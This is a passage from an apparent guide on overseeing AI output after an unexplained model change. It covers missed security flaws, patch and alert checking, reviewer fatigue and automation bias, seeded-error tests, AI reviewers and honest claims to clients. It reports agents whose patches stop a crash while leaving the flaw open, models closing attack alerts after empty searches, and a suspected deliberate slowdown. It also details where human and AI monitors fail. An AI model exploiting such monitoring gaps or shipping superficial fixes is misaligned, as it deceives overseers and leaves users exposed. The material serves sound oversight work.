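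Stenberg, who leads curl, writes that invented reports have almost disappeared since spring 2026. The difficulty now is the number of credible ones. Willison (2026) quotes him as saying that in May curl was receiving more than one report a day, twice the rate of 2025. The reports are also very long, so a company can save its reviewers time by having whoever runs the scan put a short summary of the problem at the top.

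### Flaws that the model does not report

A reviewer may lose a few hours to a false report, but will discover the mistake when they can't reproduce the fault. If the model wrongly reports that it found nothing, the reviewer has no claim to test. The number of false reports can therefore fall while the model gets seriously worse at finding real faults.

Suppose a company's AI scans 400 software components a month, and 40 of them contain one serious flaw each. The AI files at most one report per component. After an unexplained change, it files fewer reports.

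| | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 50 | 30 |
| Real flaws reported | 32 | 24 |
| False reports | 18 | 6 |
| Share of reports that are false | 36% | 20% |
| Missed flaws | 8 | 16 |

The staff don't know that there are 40 flaws, so they cannot fill in the last row or see that the number of missed flaws has doubled. They see fewer false reports and may conclude that the model has become more careful. If each false report takes two hours to disprove, they also save 24 hours a month.

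An independent search can reveal flaws that the first model missed. A specialist, or another vendor's model with a person checking its findings, examines components in which the first model found nothing. After the change there are 370 of these, 16 of them flawed. If the specialist searches 37 at random and has a 70 per cent chance of noticing each flaw in them, there is still about a one-in-three chance of finding none. A clean result from a search this small is therefore weak evidence.

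The company can also test the model on components with known flaws. If the model used to find 40 of 50 flaws and now finds 30, the drop is unlikely to be chance. This test is easy to repeat, but it covers only the kinds of flaw the company already knows about.

Published flaws can make the test too easy, because the model may remember them from training. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *PatchBench* that on average 25 per cent of agents' patches for well-known vulnerabilities closely resembled the developers' original patches. When they moved old flaws into newer versions of the programs and rewrote the surrounding code, the near-copies almost disappeared. A company can do the same, or use flaws from its own private code.

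curl's history illustrates how much one search can leave behind. In early June 2026 a security engineer finished a week of studying its code, presumably with OpenAI's models, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*. The engineer listed 22 issues, and the maintainers treated one as a confirmed vulnerability. Five months later Anthropic's scanner led them to five more. Some of those may have been in newer code, but a company should still be slow to treat one thorough search as proof that its software is safe.

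### Patches and settings

To check a patch, the reviewer first runs the report's demonstration of the fault on the old and patched versions. The fault should appear only in the old one. Many bad patches pass this test. Shen and colleagues gave 11 agents 213 patching tasks in real programs. The best agent, Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, stopped the original crash in 97.2 per cent of tasks, but its patch also withstood related inputs and preserved the program's normal behaviour in only 59.2 per cent. Raising the spending limit from $5 to $25 per task increased that figure to only 61.5 per cent, so a larger budget is a poor substitute for checking the agent's work. Newer models may do better.

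A flaw in mruby, a small version of the Ruby programming language, helps explain the gap. mruby translates a program before running it. The translator sometimes arranged a function's inputs wrongly, which caused a crash later when another part of mruby read them. The human developers had corrected the translator, but an agent instead added a check at the point of the crash. The check stopped the reported crash, but other parts of mruby could still fail in the same way, and some programs could run with the wrong inputs and give wrong answers without warning.

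The reviewer should find where the fault begins and check whether the patch changes anything there. A fuzzer, a tool that feeds a program many altered inputs, can test the patch against related cases. Shen and colleagues ran fuzzers for twenty minutes per flaw, and the first ten minutes typically produced 33 new inputs that caused the crash. To check normal behaviour, the reviewer can run ordinary inputs through the old and new versions and explain every difference in the results.

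Some faults get past even good automatic checks. *SoK* (2026), a review of the AI Cyber Challenge run by the American defence research agency DARPA, looked at patches that had passed all automatic checks. Manual review found faults in 20 of 53 patches by Claude Code, 26 of 57 by another agent, and 16 to 21 per cent of those by the most accurate systems. *PatchIsland* (2026) describes a patching system in the same competition that did much better where good functional tests existed. Of its 33 patches for flaws that the organisers had planted, one looked right but was wrong. Flaws that nobody had planted lacked such tests, and 10 of the 14 patches for them looked right but were wrong. Reviewers should therefore spend more time on old internal software with few tests.

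A patch is most dangerous when it leaves the flaw open but keeps the service running normally, because users have no reason to complain. Such patches made up 10.3 per cent of those in *Why LLMs Fail* (2026). Models in that study usually preserved normal behaviour but failed to remove the flaw, whereas both kinds of failure were common in PatchBench. Reviewers therefore need to test both that the service still works and that the flaw is gone.

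Before testing a new setting, such as a firewall rule, the reviewer should save the old one and practise restoring it. They then test that the new rule blocks the connections it should and still allows the ones the business needs.

### Alerts during an incident

During a suspected attack, monitoring software may raise hundreds of alerts a day, most of them harmless. An AI that sorts them closes some and passes the rest to an analyst. The analyst will look at those anyway, so extra review should concentrate on the closed alerts, which a person may otherwise never see.

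In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026), Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues tested how well AI investigates security alerts. They replayed four days of recorded network activity and gave GPT-4.1 1,247 alerts, of which 225 came from an attack. The model had to search the logs for evidence itself. They tried five common ways of organising its work, and even the best missed 91 of the attack alerts (40.4 per cent). About one in twelve of the alerts it closed came from the attack, so an analyst who rechecked 50 closed alerts at random would have found about four attack alerts if they recognised every one in the sample.

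The model often treated an empty search as evidence that nothing was wrong. With four of the five methods, it closed at least 88 per cent of attack alerts when its searches returned no records. But a search can come back empty because it covered the wrong machine or hour, or because the system was not keeping logs. The analyst should therefore run a new search before reading the model's explanation, and then check whether the model looked in the right places.

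The test used a single attack, so an analyst who received some of the alerts might have traced the others. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and newer models may miss fewer alerts. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), GPT-5 sorted 98 per cent of one set of alerts correctly when researchers supplied the evidence. The comparison is rough because the models and alerts differ, but it suggests that searching for evidence is a large part of the difficulty.

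When the model reviewed its own decisions in one of the methods that Tsegai and colleagues tested, it corrected 16 and introduced errors into 79. They then built a system in which a separate agent challenges each decision, and a third agent may close an alert only with good evidence that it is harmless or after a sufficiently complete search. This system missed 3.1 per cent of attack alerts, but sent 18.4 per cent of all alerts to analysts, compared with 8.5 to 14.0 per cent for the other methods. A company can apply the same rule to its staff. For example, they might close an alert about a large data transfer only after matching the transfer to a scheduled backup.

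Extra review can even lower the number of attacks detected if people check only the alerts that the AI passes on. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) sets out a mathematical model in which the automatic system detects 98.4 per cent of attacks and a human analyst recognises 90 per cent of the real ones they see. If the analyst reviews every alert, the final detection rate is about

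0.984 × 0.90 ≈ 0.886,

or 89 per cent. The false-alarm rate falls from 12.6 per cent with minimal review to 0.7 per cent, which saves a great deal of work, but the analyst also dismisses some real attacks. A second analyst should therefore confirm any decision to close an alert that the AI had marked as serious.

Actions that change who has access or shut systems down need a second person too. Dave Chismon of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) points out that defenders act on live systems, so a wrong firewall rule can cause the disruption they wanted to prevent. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports the NCSC's advice to judge automated actions by their reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. Disconnecting one laptop for an hour carries little risk by most of these measures, so one analyst can approve it. Before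 anyone shuts down the payment system, someone who did not handle the alert should confirm that it is the right system, what depends on it and how to restart it. The company needs such a person on call at night, or the rule will cause delays.

### How long a patch can wait

Holding a patch back for review became riskier in the autumn of 2026. In *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (Kris B, Ellen T and Chismon, 2026), published on 24 November, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI. Martin (2026) adds, in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses faster and more cheaply, and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything the agency had seen.

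A week later the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). The NCSC advised organisations to patch internet-connected systems "within hours (rather than days)", according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). The advice followed a test in which GPT-6.2 Astra broke through a simulated company network in all twelve attempts, the fastest in just over five hours. Nobody was defending the network, so a real attack might take longer or fail.

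Human checking was already slow before any extra review. High and critical flaws found in Project Glasswing took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down its reports. Five months into the project, only 9.8 per cent of the findings had reached a maintainer, according to VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities. Ordinary updates add to the load. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said that large suppliers now fix hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). If the suspect model did not write or alter a supplier's patch, the patch should go through the company's usual tests without extra review.

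For patches that do need extra review, the company can estimate a time limit by comparing what the review saves with what the delay costs:

longest wait = (q × c × D) / (h × L),

where q is the chance that the patch would break the service, c is the chance that the reviewer notices this, D is the damage from such a failure, h is the chance per day that someone breaks in through the open flaw, and L is the loss from a break-in. The top line is what the review saves on average, and the bottom line is the cost of one day's delay.

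Suppose q is 10 per cent, c is 70 per cent and D is $60,000. The review then saves $4,200 on average. A break-in would cost $500,000. The daily chances of a break-in given below are assumptions.

| System | Chance of a break-in per day | Cost of a day's delay | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer website | 2% | $10,000 | 10 hours |
| Customer website, if staff can undo the patch quickly and a failure costs only $6,000 | 2% | $10,000 | 1 hour |
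| Internal system | 0.1% | $500 | 8 days |

The formula helps compare systems even though nobody knows the exact chance of a break-in. If that chance doubles, the time limit halves. Preparing a quick way to undo the patch also makes the wait much shorter, because a failure then does less damage.

The formula counts only failures of the service. A patch that fixes only part of the flaw usually leaves the system at least as safe as before, so staff can release it while they check whether it is complete, provided they keep the case open. Before release, they have to check that the patch doesn't break the service or create a new weakness.

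Time should be counted from when the company learns of the flaw, including time in the queue. The count may need to start earlier if the flaw is already public. Since 26 October 2026, for example, curl has handled reports of low and medium severity in the open, so attackers can read about a flaw before the release that fixes it. Stenberg accepts this risk for minor flaws, but the project treats serious ones differently. In *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, Stenberg (2026) explains that the project brought its October release forward by a few weeks after a report of one significant flaw.

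The company should also decide in advance what happens if time runs out before the review is finished, and who makes the decision. If staff can undo the patch, they can release it and watch the service closely. If they can't, they can take the system off the internet or restrict it to a few users until the review is finished. Both options have drawbacks, but they prevent a patch from being delayed because nobody wanted to approve it.

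## Keeping reviewers accurate under a larger load

Reviewers who have more AI work to check may catch a smaller share of its errors. In the company with 1,000 outputs a week and an error rate of 4 per cent, reviewers who read everything and catch 70 per cent of errors let 12 of the 40 escape. If the heavier load lowers their catch rate to 55 per cent, 18 escape, more than the 16.5 that escaped before the model changed. Reading everything, which takes 250 hours a week, is still better than continuing to read a quarter of the outputs, which would let 33 errors escape. But the number returns to 16.5 or lower only if reviewers catch at least about 59 per cent of errors.

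### Time pressure and fatigue

When reviewers with fixed hours check more outputs, they have less time for each, and fatigue reduces the usable time further. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output in high-stakes settings, cites evidence from patent offices on the effects of having less time per item. After a promotion that cuts the hours allowed for each application, examiners search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid. A manager could easily miss such a decline because only the errors that reviewers find can be counted.

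Even a careful reviewer may skim when time is short. *Queue & AI* (2026) works out mathematically how a sensible reviewer would divide scarce time. As time becomes scarcer, the reviewer stops checking the least suspicious drafts and spends less time on all the others, including the most suspicious. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people oversee AI agents, participants under time pressure put finishing the task ahead of understanding how the agent had produced the result, and some did not notice at the time that they were checking less. Asking reviewers whether they still feel attentive is therefore a poor test of whether they are.

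### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough checking. A 2025 randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, measured it in 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's suggestions. For half of the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six suggestions. These doctors scored 73.3 per cent on average, against 84.9 per cent for the others, and the gap was 14 points after statistical adjustment. About 70 per cent of the doctors consulted the suggestions, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

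Approving a finished draft is closer to what reviewers do during extra review. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which 20 American primary care doctors edited 18 AI-written replies to patients, four of which contained errors. On average the doctors missed two-thirds of the faulty replies, and only one doctor corrected all four. Afterwards, 90 per cent of the doctors described the drafts as trustworthy. This was a simulation, and doctors may take more care when a real patient will read the reply. But more than a fifth of the drafts were faulty, so the doctors had far more chances to become suspicious than someone reading outputs with an error rate of 4 per cent.

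Automation bias does not explain all of these misses, because experts also miss many errors in people's work. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that in controlled trials of scientific peer review, reviewers found only a quarter to a third of the errors that researchers had inserted into a manuscript, and training helped little. For long and difficult documents, even a catch rate of 55 per cent may be optimistic.

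### Why people miss rare errors

People also miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner demonstrated it in 2005 in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*. Volunteers looked for tools among other objects in pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. They missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when only one picture in a hundred did.

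Later research suggests that people who rarely find targets miss more of them, mainly because they give up each search sooner and become less willing to call a doubtful object a target. Some of the laboratory misses may also have been slips, since in another experiment people who could correct their last answer often caught their own mistakes.

The best evidence that the effect also applies to experts comes from a hospital. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of 14 breast radiologists over nine months. About 1 per cent of the images the radiologists read in that time showed cancer, and they missed 30 per cent of the added cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in one laboratory session, where half showed cancer, and missed 12 per cent of the cancers. All six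 found seven of the 15 cancers that had been missed in normal work. False alarms rose from 20 to 27 per cent in the laboratory, though this could be due to chance.

Besides the difference in the number of cancers, the radiologists in the laboratory knew that they were in a study and that no patient depended on them. That should have made them less careful, if anything, so it is unlikely to explain the better result.

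All of these experiments used pictures, so the effect may not be as strong when people check contracts or code. A reviewer who has written down ten requirements has to answer ten definite questions, which makes it harder to stop early. But an overall error rate of 4 per cent can hide much rarer kinds of error. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a mobile game about airport security in which players found 92 per cent of the forbidden items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time. A legal reviewer who sees a wrong date every day and a missing liability clause twice a year may likewise become good at finding wrong dates but overlook the missing clause.

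Adding reviewers helps only if the company combines their findings in the right way. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous blood cells. When 10 per cent of the images showed one, students working alone missed 51 per cent of them, and the majority verdict of seven students was worse still. If each of three reviewers independently has a 49 per cent chance of noticing an error, at least two of them will notice it

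0.49³ + 3 × 0.49² × 0.51 ≈ 48.5%

of the time, but at least one will notice it 1 − 0.51³ ≈ 87 per cent of the time. In practice reviewers often miss the same errors, so the gain is smaller. A company with two or three reviewers per output should still investigate every problem that any of them reports, and not put it to a vote.

### Limiting the volume and telling reviewers what to expect

The most direct remedy is to limit how much each person reviews. If the company allows four hours of close reading a day, a reviewer can check 16 outputs a day at 15 minutes each, or 80 a week, so 1,000 outputs a week need 13 reviewers. A company with eight reviewers can check 640 and has to postpone the other 360 or release some of them unread. The four-hour limit is an assumption, and the company should lower it if reviewers find fewer errors late in the day.

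The review software can record warning signs. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests watching whether reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, whether complex work gets no more time than simple work, and whether reviewers disagree with the AI less often. Any of these could also mean that reviewers have become more practised or the model has improved, so they justify measuring the catch rate but don't prove that it has dropped.

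The same paper recommends rotating people between tasks, or between work with and without AI, and barring anyone who benefits from an approval from reviewing. Both are sensible, but neither has evidence comparable to the trials above. Reviewers also need the authority to reject an output without first persuading the person waiting for it. A tired reviewer will approve more outputs if only rejections lead to arguments.

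Managers should also tell reviewers honestly how often the model seems to err. If they have to guess, they should guess high. In Lijo's example, a missed error takes ten hours to repair and the true error rate is 4 per cent. A reviewer who believes errors are ten times rarer than they are will not check at all and loses about 11 minutes per output, counting later repairs, while one who believes they are ten times more common checks too long and loses about seven. Announcing that a model is under suspicion may therefore improve reviewing for a while, but the improvement could fade if reviewers find nothing for days.

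Several other remedies have failed to remove the prevalence effect in the laboratory. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, list several, including making people wait before they answer, splitting the picture into two parts, and showing searchers which areas they had not yet looked at. A rule that a reviewer must keep a document open for at least ten minutes may do no better, because the reviewer can spend the time on something else.

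### Forming an answer first and highlighting doubtful passages

Reviewers who work out their own answer before seeing the AI's can compare the two, but they can still abandon a right answer for a wrong one. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts gave their own estimates and then saw an AI's. In 560 assessments with AI support, they replaced a correct judgement with the AI's wrong one 38 times (about 7 per cent) and corrected a mistake of their own 29 times. Under time pressure, such reversals were no more frequent, but the estimates were less accurate.

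*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of similar design with 46 doctors working in dermatology. Each answered 16 questions, then saw the AI's answer and its sources, rated whether the sources supported that answer, and could change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent, with 110 answers changed from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong.

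Citations greatly affected whether the doctors kept a correct answer when the AI was wrong. They kept it in 23 of 25 cases when they judged that no source supported the AI, but in only 8 of 23 when they judged that at least one did. These doctors had looked at the sources, so telling reviewers to open the citations is not enough. A reviewer should write down what the source establishes and compare that with the AI's exact claim, as in the check of *Kelly* in the housing case.

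The two experiments had no comparison group that saw the AI's answer first, so they can't show how much it helps for reviewers to answer first. They do suggest that when the reviewer and the AI disagree, neither answer should be accepted automatically. In the dermatology study, when only one of them was right, it was the AI 171 times and the doctor 48 times. For high-impact work, a second expert should therefore see both answers without knowing which is whose.

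Highlighting doubtful passages has produced larger gains. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors* describes a field experiment in which researchers at the consulting firm Accenture wrote company profiles from ChatGPT drafts. One group saw the plain draft. A second also saw orange marks on possibly false statements and a blue list of items the prompt had asked for but the draft left out. A third saw all of this plus purple marks on text that matched known sources. The first group noticed 17 per cent of the omissions, the second 54 per cent and the third 48 per cent. Using all three colours made the two tasks take 43 and 61 per cent longer, while the orange and blue markings alone did not add a significant amount of time.

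Algorithms and people prepared these highlights together, but an automatic tool would mark some sound passages and miss some errors. The researchers also left some errors unhighlighted on purpose, as attention checks. It would be a mistake to let people decide for themselves whether they need the help, because all three groups were about equally confident that they now knew what errors to look for, even though their results differed greatly.

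In the 2026 trial *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors diagnosed six cases with suggestions from ChatGPT-5.1, half of which contained deliberate errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic light for each suggestion, based on the average rating by three models from different families. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other group, with a margin of error from 1.4 to 13.9. Because the doctors saw both aids together, the trial doesn't show which one helped. A company could use such automated ratings to decide where reviewers look first, but the lights would have far fewer errors to flag in most offices than in this trial.

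### Measuring the catch rate with seeded errors

Without a test, the company can't know whether reviewers catch 70 or 55 per cent of errors, because nobody has a list of the ones they missed. It can estimate the rate by seeding the work with known errors and counting how many the reviewers catch. Airports have long used a similar test. According to Becker and colleagues, many countries require software that projects images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage, tells the screener straight away that the weapon was a test, and sends screeners with poor monthly results for more training.

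Suppose the company seeds 30 errors in a week and reviewers find 21. The estimated catch rate is 21/30, or 70 per cent, but 30 is a small sample. The Wilson interval, a standard way to express the uncertainty, is

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where p is the share found, n is the number of seeded errors, and z is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence. With p = 0.7 and n = 30, the interval runs from 52 to 83 per cent. If staff read all 1,000 outputs, that means between about 7 and 19 escaped errors a week. The company can't tell from this result whether full coverage has brought the number below 16.5.

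If the company seeds 30 errors a week for four weeks and reviewers find 84 of the 120, the interval for the catch rate narrows to 61 to 77 per cent, or about 9 to 15 escaped errors. That would be good evidence that the catch rate is above the 59 per cent the company needs, provided the rate did not change much during the month. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a drop from 70 to 55 per cent, the company would need about 160 seeded errors before the drop and 160 after.

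The result also depends on how closely the seeded errors resemble the model's own, so the best ones are copies of mistakes the model has made in similar work. The seeded errors should vary in difficulty and include omissions, because the overall score can hide a weakness. For example, reviewers who find 18 of 20 wrong statements but only 3 of 10 omissions score 21 out of 30 overall. If the worry is that the model has become overcautious, the omissions score matters more.

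Seeded errors can also improve reviewing. Becker and colleagues had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls in 250 displays, of which 10 per cent contained a T. The students found more of these Ts when the researchers added 50 displays and showed the right answer after each added one. False alarms stayed below about 2 per cent. The benefit grew with the share of added displays that contained the same letter as the real target, so seeding wrong dates will probably not help reviewers notice missing clauses. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, an analysis of many such experiments, explains that feedback works by changing how often people expect targets to appear.

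Earlier results were less favourable. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, and only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, but these also increased false alarms. Epping and colleagues found the same trade-off in a field experiment with 290 people on a medical labelling platform. People missed fewer cancerous cells but raised more false alarms when half of the test images showed such a cell, instead of a fifth.

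These experiments used many more test items than a company normally would. One in six of the displays shown to Becker's students was a test, as was one in three of the images shown to Epping's participants. Thirty seeded errors among 1,000 outputs raise the share of faulty work that reviewers see from 4 to about 7 per cent, which is enough to measure the catch rate but may not improve it much. The higher share could also make the measured rate slightly higher than the rate for real errors alone. To improve the catch rate as well, reviewers could start the day with a short set of practice documents, half of them faulty, and see the answers before turning to real work.

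### Keeping seeded errors out of real use

Reviewers will miss some seeded errors, and one that reaches a client or a court does the same harm as a real error, so a reviewer's approval must never release work that contains one. Evans and colleagues gave their test cases invented patient names and numbers and blocked the cases from any official report, and no radiologist in the clinic reported recognising one.

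A company can similarly have someone who does not review the work copy an output, put an error into the copy and enter the copy's number in a register that reviewers and AI agents cannot read. The release software checks this register and blocks any listed item from being sent, filed or merged, whatever the reviewer decides. It reveals the error after the reviewer's decision. The original still needs its own review, preferably by a different reviewer. At the end of each week, the person in charge of the register accounts for every copy and deletes it from shared folders and search indexes so that colleagues don't reuse the text and agents don't learn from it.

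Code with seeded errors belongs in a separate copy of the project that nobody can merge into the main version, and no one should open a real security hole in a live system for a test. Staff should know that seeded errors exist, but not when they will appear. Managers should use the results to adjust workloads and training. If managers use the results to punish individuals, reviewers will hunt for the seeded errors and report every trivial issue.

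### A second AI as reviewer

A second AI can read all 1,000 outputs in hours at a low price. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several models and two commercial reviewing tools. The best system, GPT-5.5, found 71 errors for about 30 cents a paper, and the worst found 30 errors. Running the same model three times did not uncover more errors, but combining all the systems raised the total to 93. The seven errors that no system found were all omissions, such as the removal of a statement that the researchers had reported all their measures.

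Newer models may do better, but any model's false alarms also matter, and the test didn't measure them. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments, about 51 per paper, to find its 71 errors. Some of the other comments may also have been right, because the original papers had flaws of their own. A human reviewer still has to go through the comments, which can take longer than reading the paper.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, studied omissions using AI-written medical notes and the conversations behind them. They compared how AI judges scored a sound note and a version of it with one flaw. Depending on the design, the judges scored the flawed version lower in 79 to 94 per cent of cases when a fact had been added or altered, but in only 50 to 63 per cent when a fact was missing. Guessing would give 50 per cent. Rewording the question or taking several votes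 did not solve the problem. Having the AI first list the facts in the conversation and then look for each one in the note helped, but the version of this method that found the most omissions still caught only 37 per cent of them and raised false alarms on 6 per cent of sound notes. According to Fox and colleagues, doctors in another study noticed omissions about as often as other errors, so human reviewers may best use their time looking for what is missing.

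The reviewing model should come from a different vendor than the suspect model. A copy of the same model may share its faults, and Queen and Zou found that models favour their own work when they grade it. A different model can still find whatever the question suggests, which is the weakness of the Gemini audit that went looking for deliberate slowdowns. A neutral instruction does not mention who wrote the work, what anyone suspects or how many errors to expect. For example:

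> First list every requirement in the request and every fact in the source documents that the answer needs. For each, state whether the draft includes it correctly, gets it wrong or leaves it out, and quote the passage you relied on. Then list any claim in the draft that the sources do not support. The draft may contain no errors. If you find none, say so.

Requiring reviewers to check every item matters because Lijo's AI reviewers tended to look up either nearly everything or nothing, depending on the error rate they were told.

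Before using the AI reviewer, the company should test it on outputs known to be good as well as outputs with known errors. Specialists choose 50 good outputs that they have checked thoroughly, mix in 50 others with one seeded error each, and give the AI all 100 in random order. Suppose it reports a problem in ten of the good outputs and finds 35 of the 50 errors. If it performs the same on a normal week's work, it will flag 20% of the good outputs and find 70% of the errors.

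| | Outputs with an error | Outputs without an error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI reports a problem | 28 | 192 | 220 |
| AI reports none | 12 | 768 | 780 |

Only about one report in eight is then correct, even though the AI correctly passed 80 per cent of the good outputs in the test. A manager who saw 220 reported errors without knowing this would think the suspect model's performance had collapsed. The number of false reports is also uncertain, because ten false alarms in 50 good outputs is compatible with a false alarm rate anywhere from 11 to 33 per cent.

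Repeating the test with a leading instruction, such as "find where the model sabotaged this work", measures how much the wording affects the AI's reports. If the AI then reports problems in 30 of the 50 good outputs instead of 10, the wording probably caused most of the extra reports.

The AI's reports are most useful as a supplement to human reading. If people catch 55 per cent of errors, the AI catches 70 per cent and their misses are unrelated, together they miss 0.45 × 0.30 = 13.5 per cent, or about five of the 40 errors. If the AI finds everything that people find, the two together miss 12. Both figures assume that people act on every correct report, which they may not do when seven out of eight reports are false. Reviewers should finish their own reading of high-impact work before they open the AI's list, so that the list does not influence where they look. For other work, they can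 start with the outputs the AI flagged and add a random sample of the rest. The company should repeat the test with each new version of the reviewing model, since that model can also change without explanation.

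## Working out what extra review guarantees

By reviewing a sample of AI work, an organisation can show only an upper limit on how often the model made errors that its reviewers can recognise. Even accurate reviewers cannot guarantee that the work is free of errors. The limit applies to the kind of work and the period they sampled.

### A claim that the evidence supports

Suppose a law firm's reviewers read 75 randomly chosen contract summaries a week for four weeks and notice one serious error in the 300. They also find 84 of 120 seeded errors, a catch rate of 70 per cent. For one noticed error in 300 at that catch rate, the rule of three gives a limit of about 2.2 per cent. The firm could tell a client:

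> In the past four weeks our lawyers read 300 randomly chosen AI summaries of contracts and noticed one serious error. In tests they noticed about 70 per cent of such errors. On that basis we are 95 per cent confident that the AI made serious errors, of the kinds we tested for, in less than 2.2 per cent of its contract summaries in that period.

The 2.2 per cent figure is an upper limit. The best estimate is 1 / (0.7 × 300), or about 0.5 per cent. The limit also assumes that reviewers catch 70 per cent of errors, but after a test with only 120 seeded errors, the true catch rate could be as low as 61 per cent. That would raise the limit to 2.6 per cent, which is the figure a cautious firm would quote.

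The most important qualification is "of the kinds we tested for". Suppose none of the reviewers knows Dutch law, and the model misreads a Dutch clause in one summary in ten. The colleagues who wrote the seeded errors don't know Dutch law either, so the test contains no such mistake. The reviewers would still find one error in 300 summaries and catch 70 per cent of the seeded errors, even though more than a tenth of the summaries were wrong.

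The claim covers only contract summaries, not the firm's court filings. It is also an average over four weeks. If the model made errors in 5 per cent of summaries in one of those weeks and none in the others, the reviewers would still notice at most one error about a quarter of the time. The claim does not extend to next week, because whatever changed the model could change it again.

Clients may care more about the errors that remain after review. For every error that reviewers notice in the outputs they read, they miss on average

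(1 − c) / c

others, where c is the catch rate. That is 0.43 errors at a catch rate of 70 per cent and 0.82 at 55 per cent.

Several simpler claims sound better but go beyond the evidence.

| Claim | Problem | What the firm can say |
|---|---|---|
| "A lawyer checks all our AI work" | It may be true, but the lawyer may miss many errors | The coverage and the measured catch rate |
| "Our reviewed work contains no errors" | Reviewers miss some of the errors they read | The limit, with its qualifications |
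| "The model is back to normal" | Few errors in four weeks do not show that the cause has gone | The limit for those four weeks |
| "A serious incident cannot happen" | A few hundred outputs are far too few to show this | Which actions the software prevents the AI from taking |

### What a second reviewer adds

In the company whose model makes 40 errors in 1,000 outputs a week, reviewers who read every output and catch 70 per cent of the errors miss 12. If a second person also reads every output and catches 70 per cent of those 12, 3.6 remain (12 × 0.3). This assumes that the errors the first reader missed are no harder to find than any others. If the second reader catches only 40 per cent of them, 7.2 remain.

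The lower figure is realistic even if the two readers never speak to each other. Suppose 20 of the 40 errors are obvious enough that every reader finds them, and each reader has a 40 per cent chance of finding each of the other 20. On average, the first reader finds 20 + 8 = 28 errors, which is 70 per cent. The 12 that remain are all hard to find, so the second reader finds only 4.8 more on average. Panko's groups of three students also found fewer errors than they would have if their misses had been unrelated.

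At $20 a check, each reading of all 1,000 outputs costs $20,000.

| Reading | Errors found | Cost per error found |
|---|---|---|
| First | 28 | $714 |
| Second, finding 70% of what is left | 8.4 | $2,381 |
| Second, finding 40% of what is left | 4.8 | $4,167 |

In both cases, a second reading of every output loses money if an escaped error costs $2,000 on average, but a second reading of the 200 high-impact outputs, where an error costs $9,000, pays for itself.

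A second reader helps more if they are likely to miss different things from the first. A lawyer and an accountant will probably find more problems in a contract with a pricing formula than two lawyers would. The second reader should also work without seeing the first one's comments, because those draw attention to passages that someone has already examined.

### Estimating the errors that nobody found

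Two reviewers' lists can also give an idea of how many errors both of them missed. Suppose Anna and Ben read the same long report separately. Anna finds 12 errors, Ben finds 10, and six are on both lists. Ben found six of Anna's 12, so he seems to catch about half of all errors. If his ten errors are half of the total, the report contains 20. In general,

estimated total = (Anna's errors × Ben's errors) / errors in common = 12 × 10 / 6 = 20.

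Together they found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different errors, so about four remain unseen.

Biologists developed this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They catch some, mark and release them, and see what share of the next catch is marked. *Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) studies its use in software inspections, where a team can use the estimate to decide whether to inspect a document again. Unlike seeding errors, this method works with the model's own mistakes and needs no preparation.

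But with so few errors, the estimate is very sensitive to the overlap. If Anna and Ben had both found five of the same errors, the formula would give a total of 24, with seven unseen. If they had both found seven of the same errors, it would give about 17, with two unseen. A team should therefore combine the counts from many documents before relying on the estimate.

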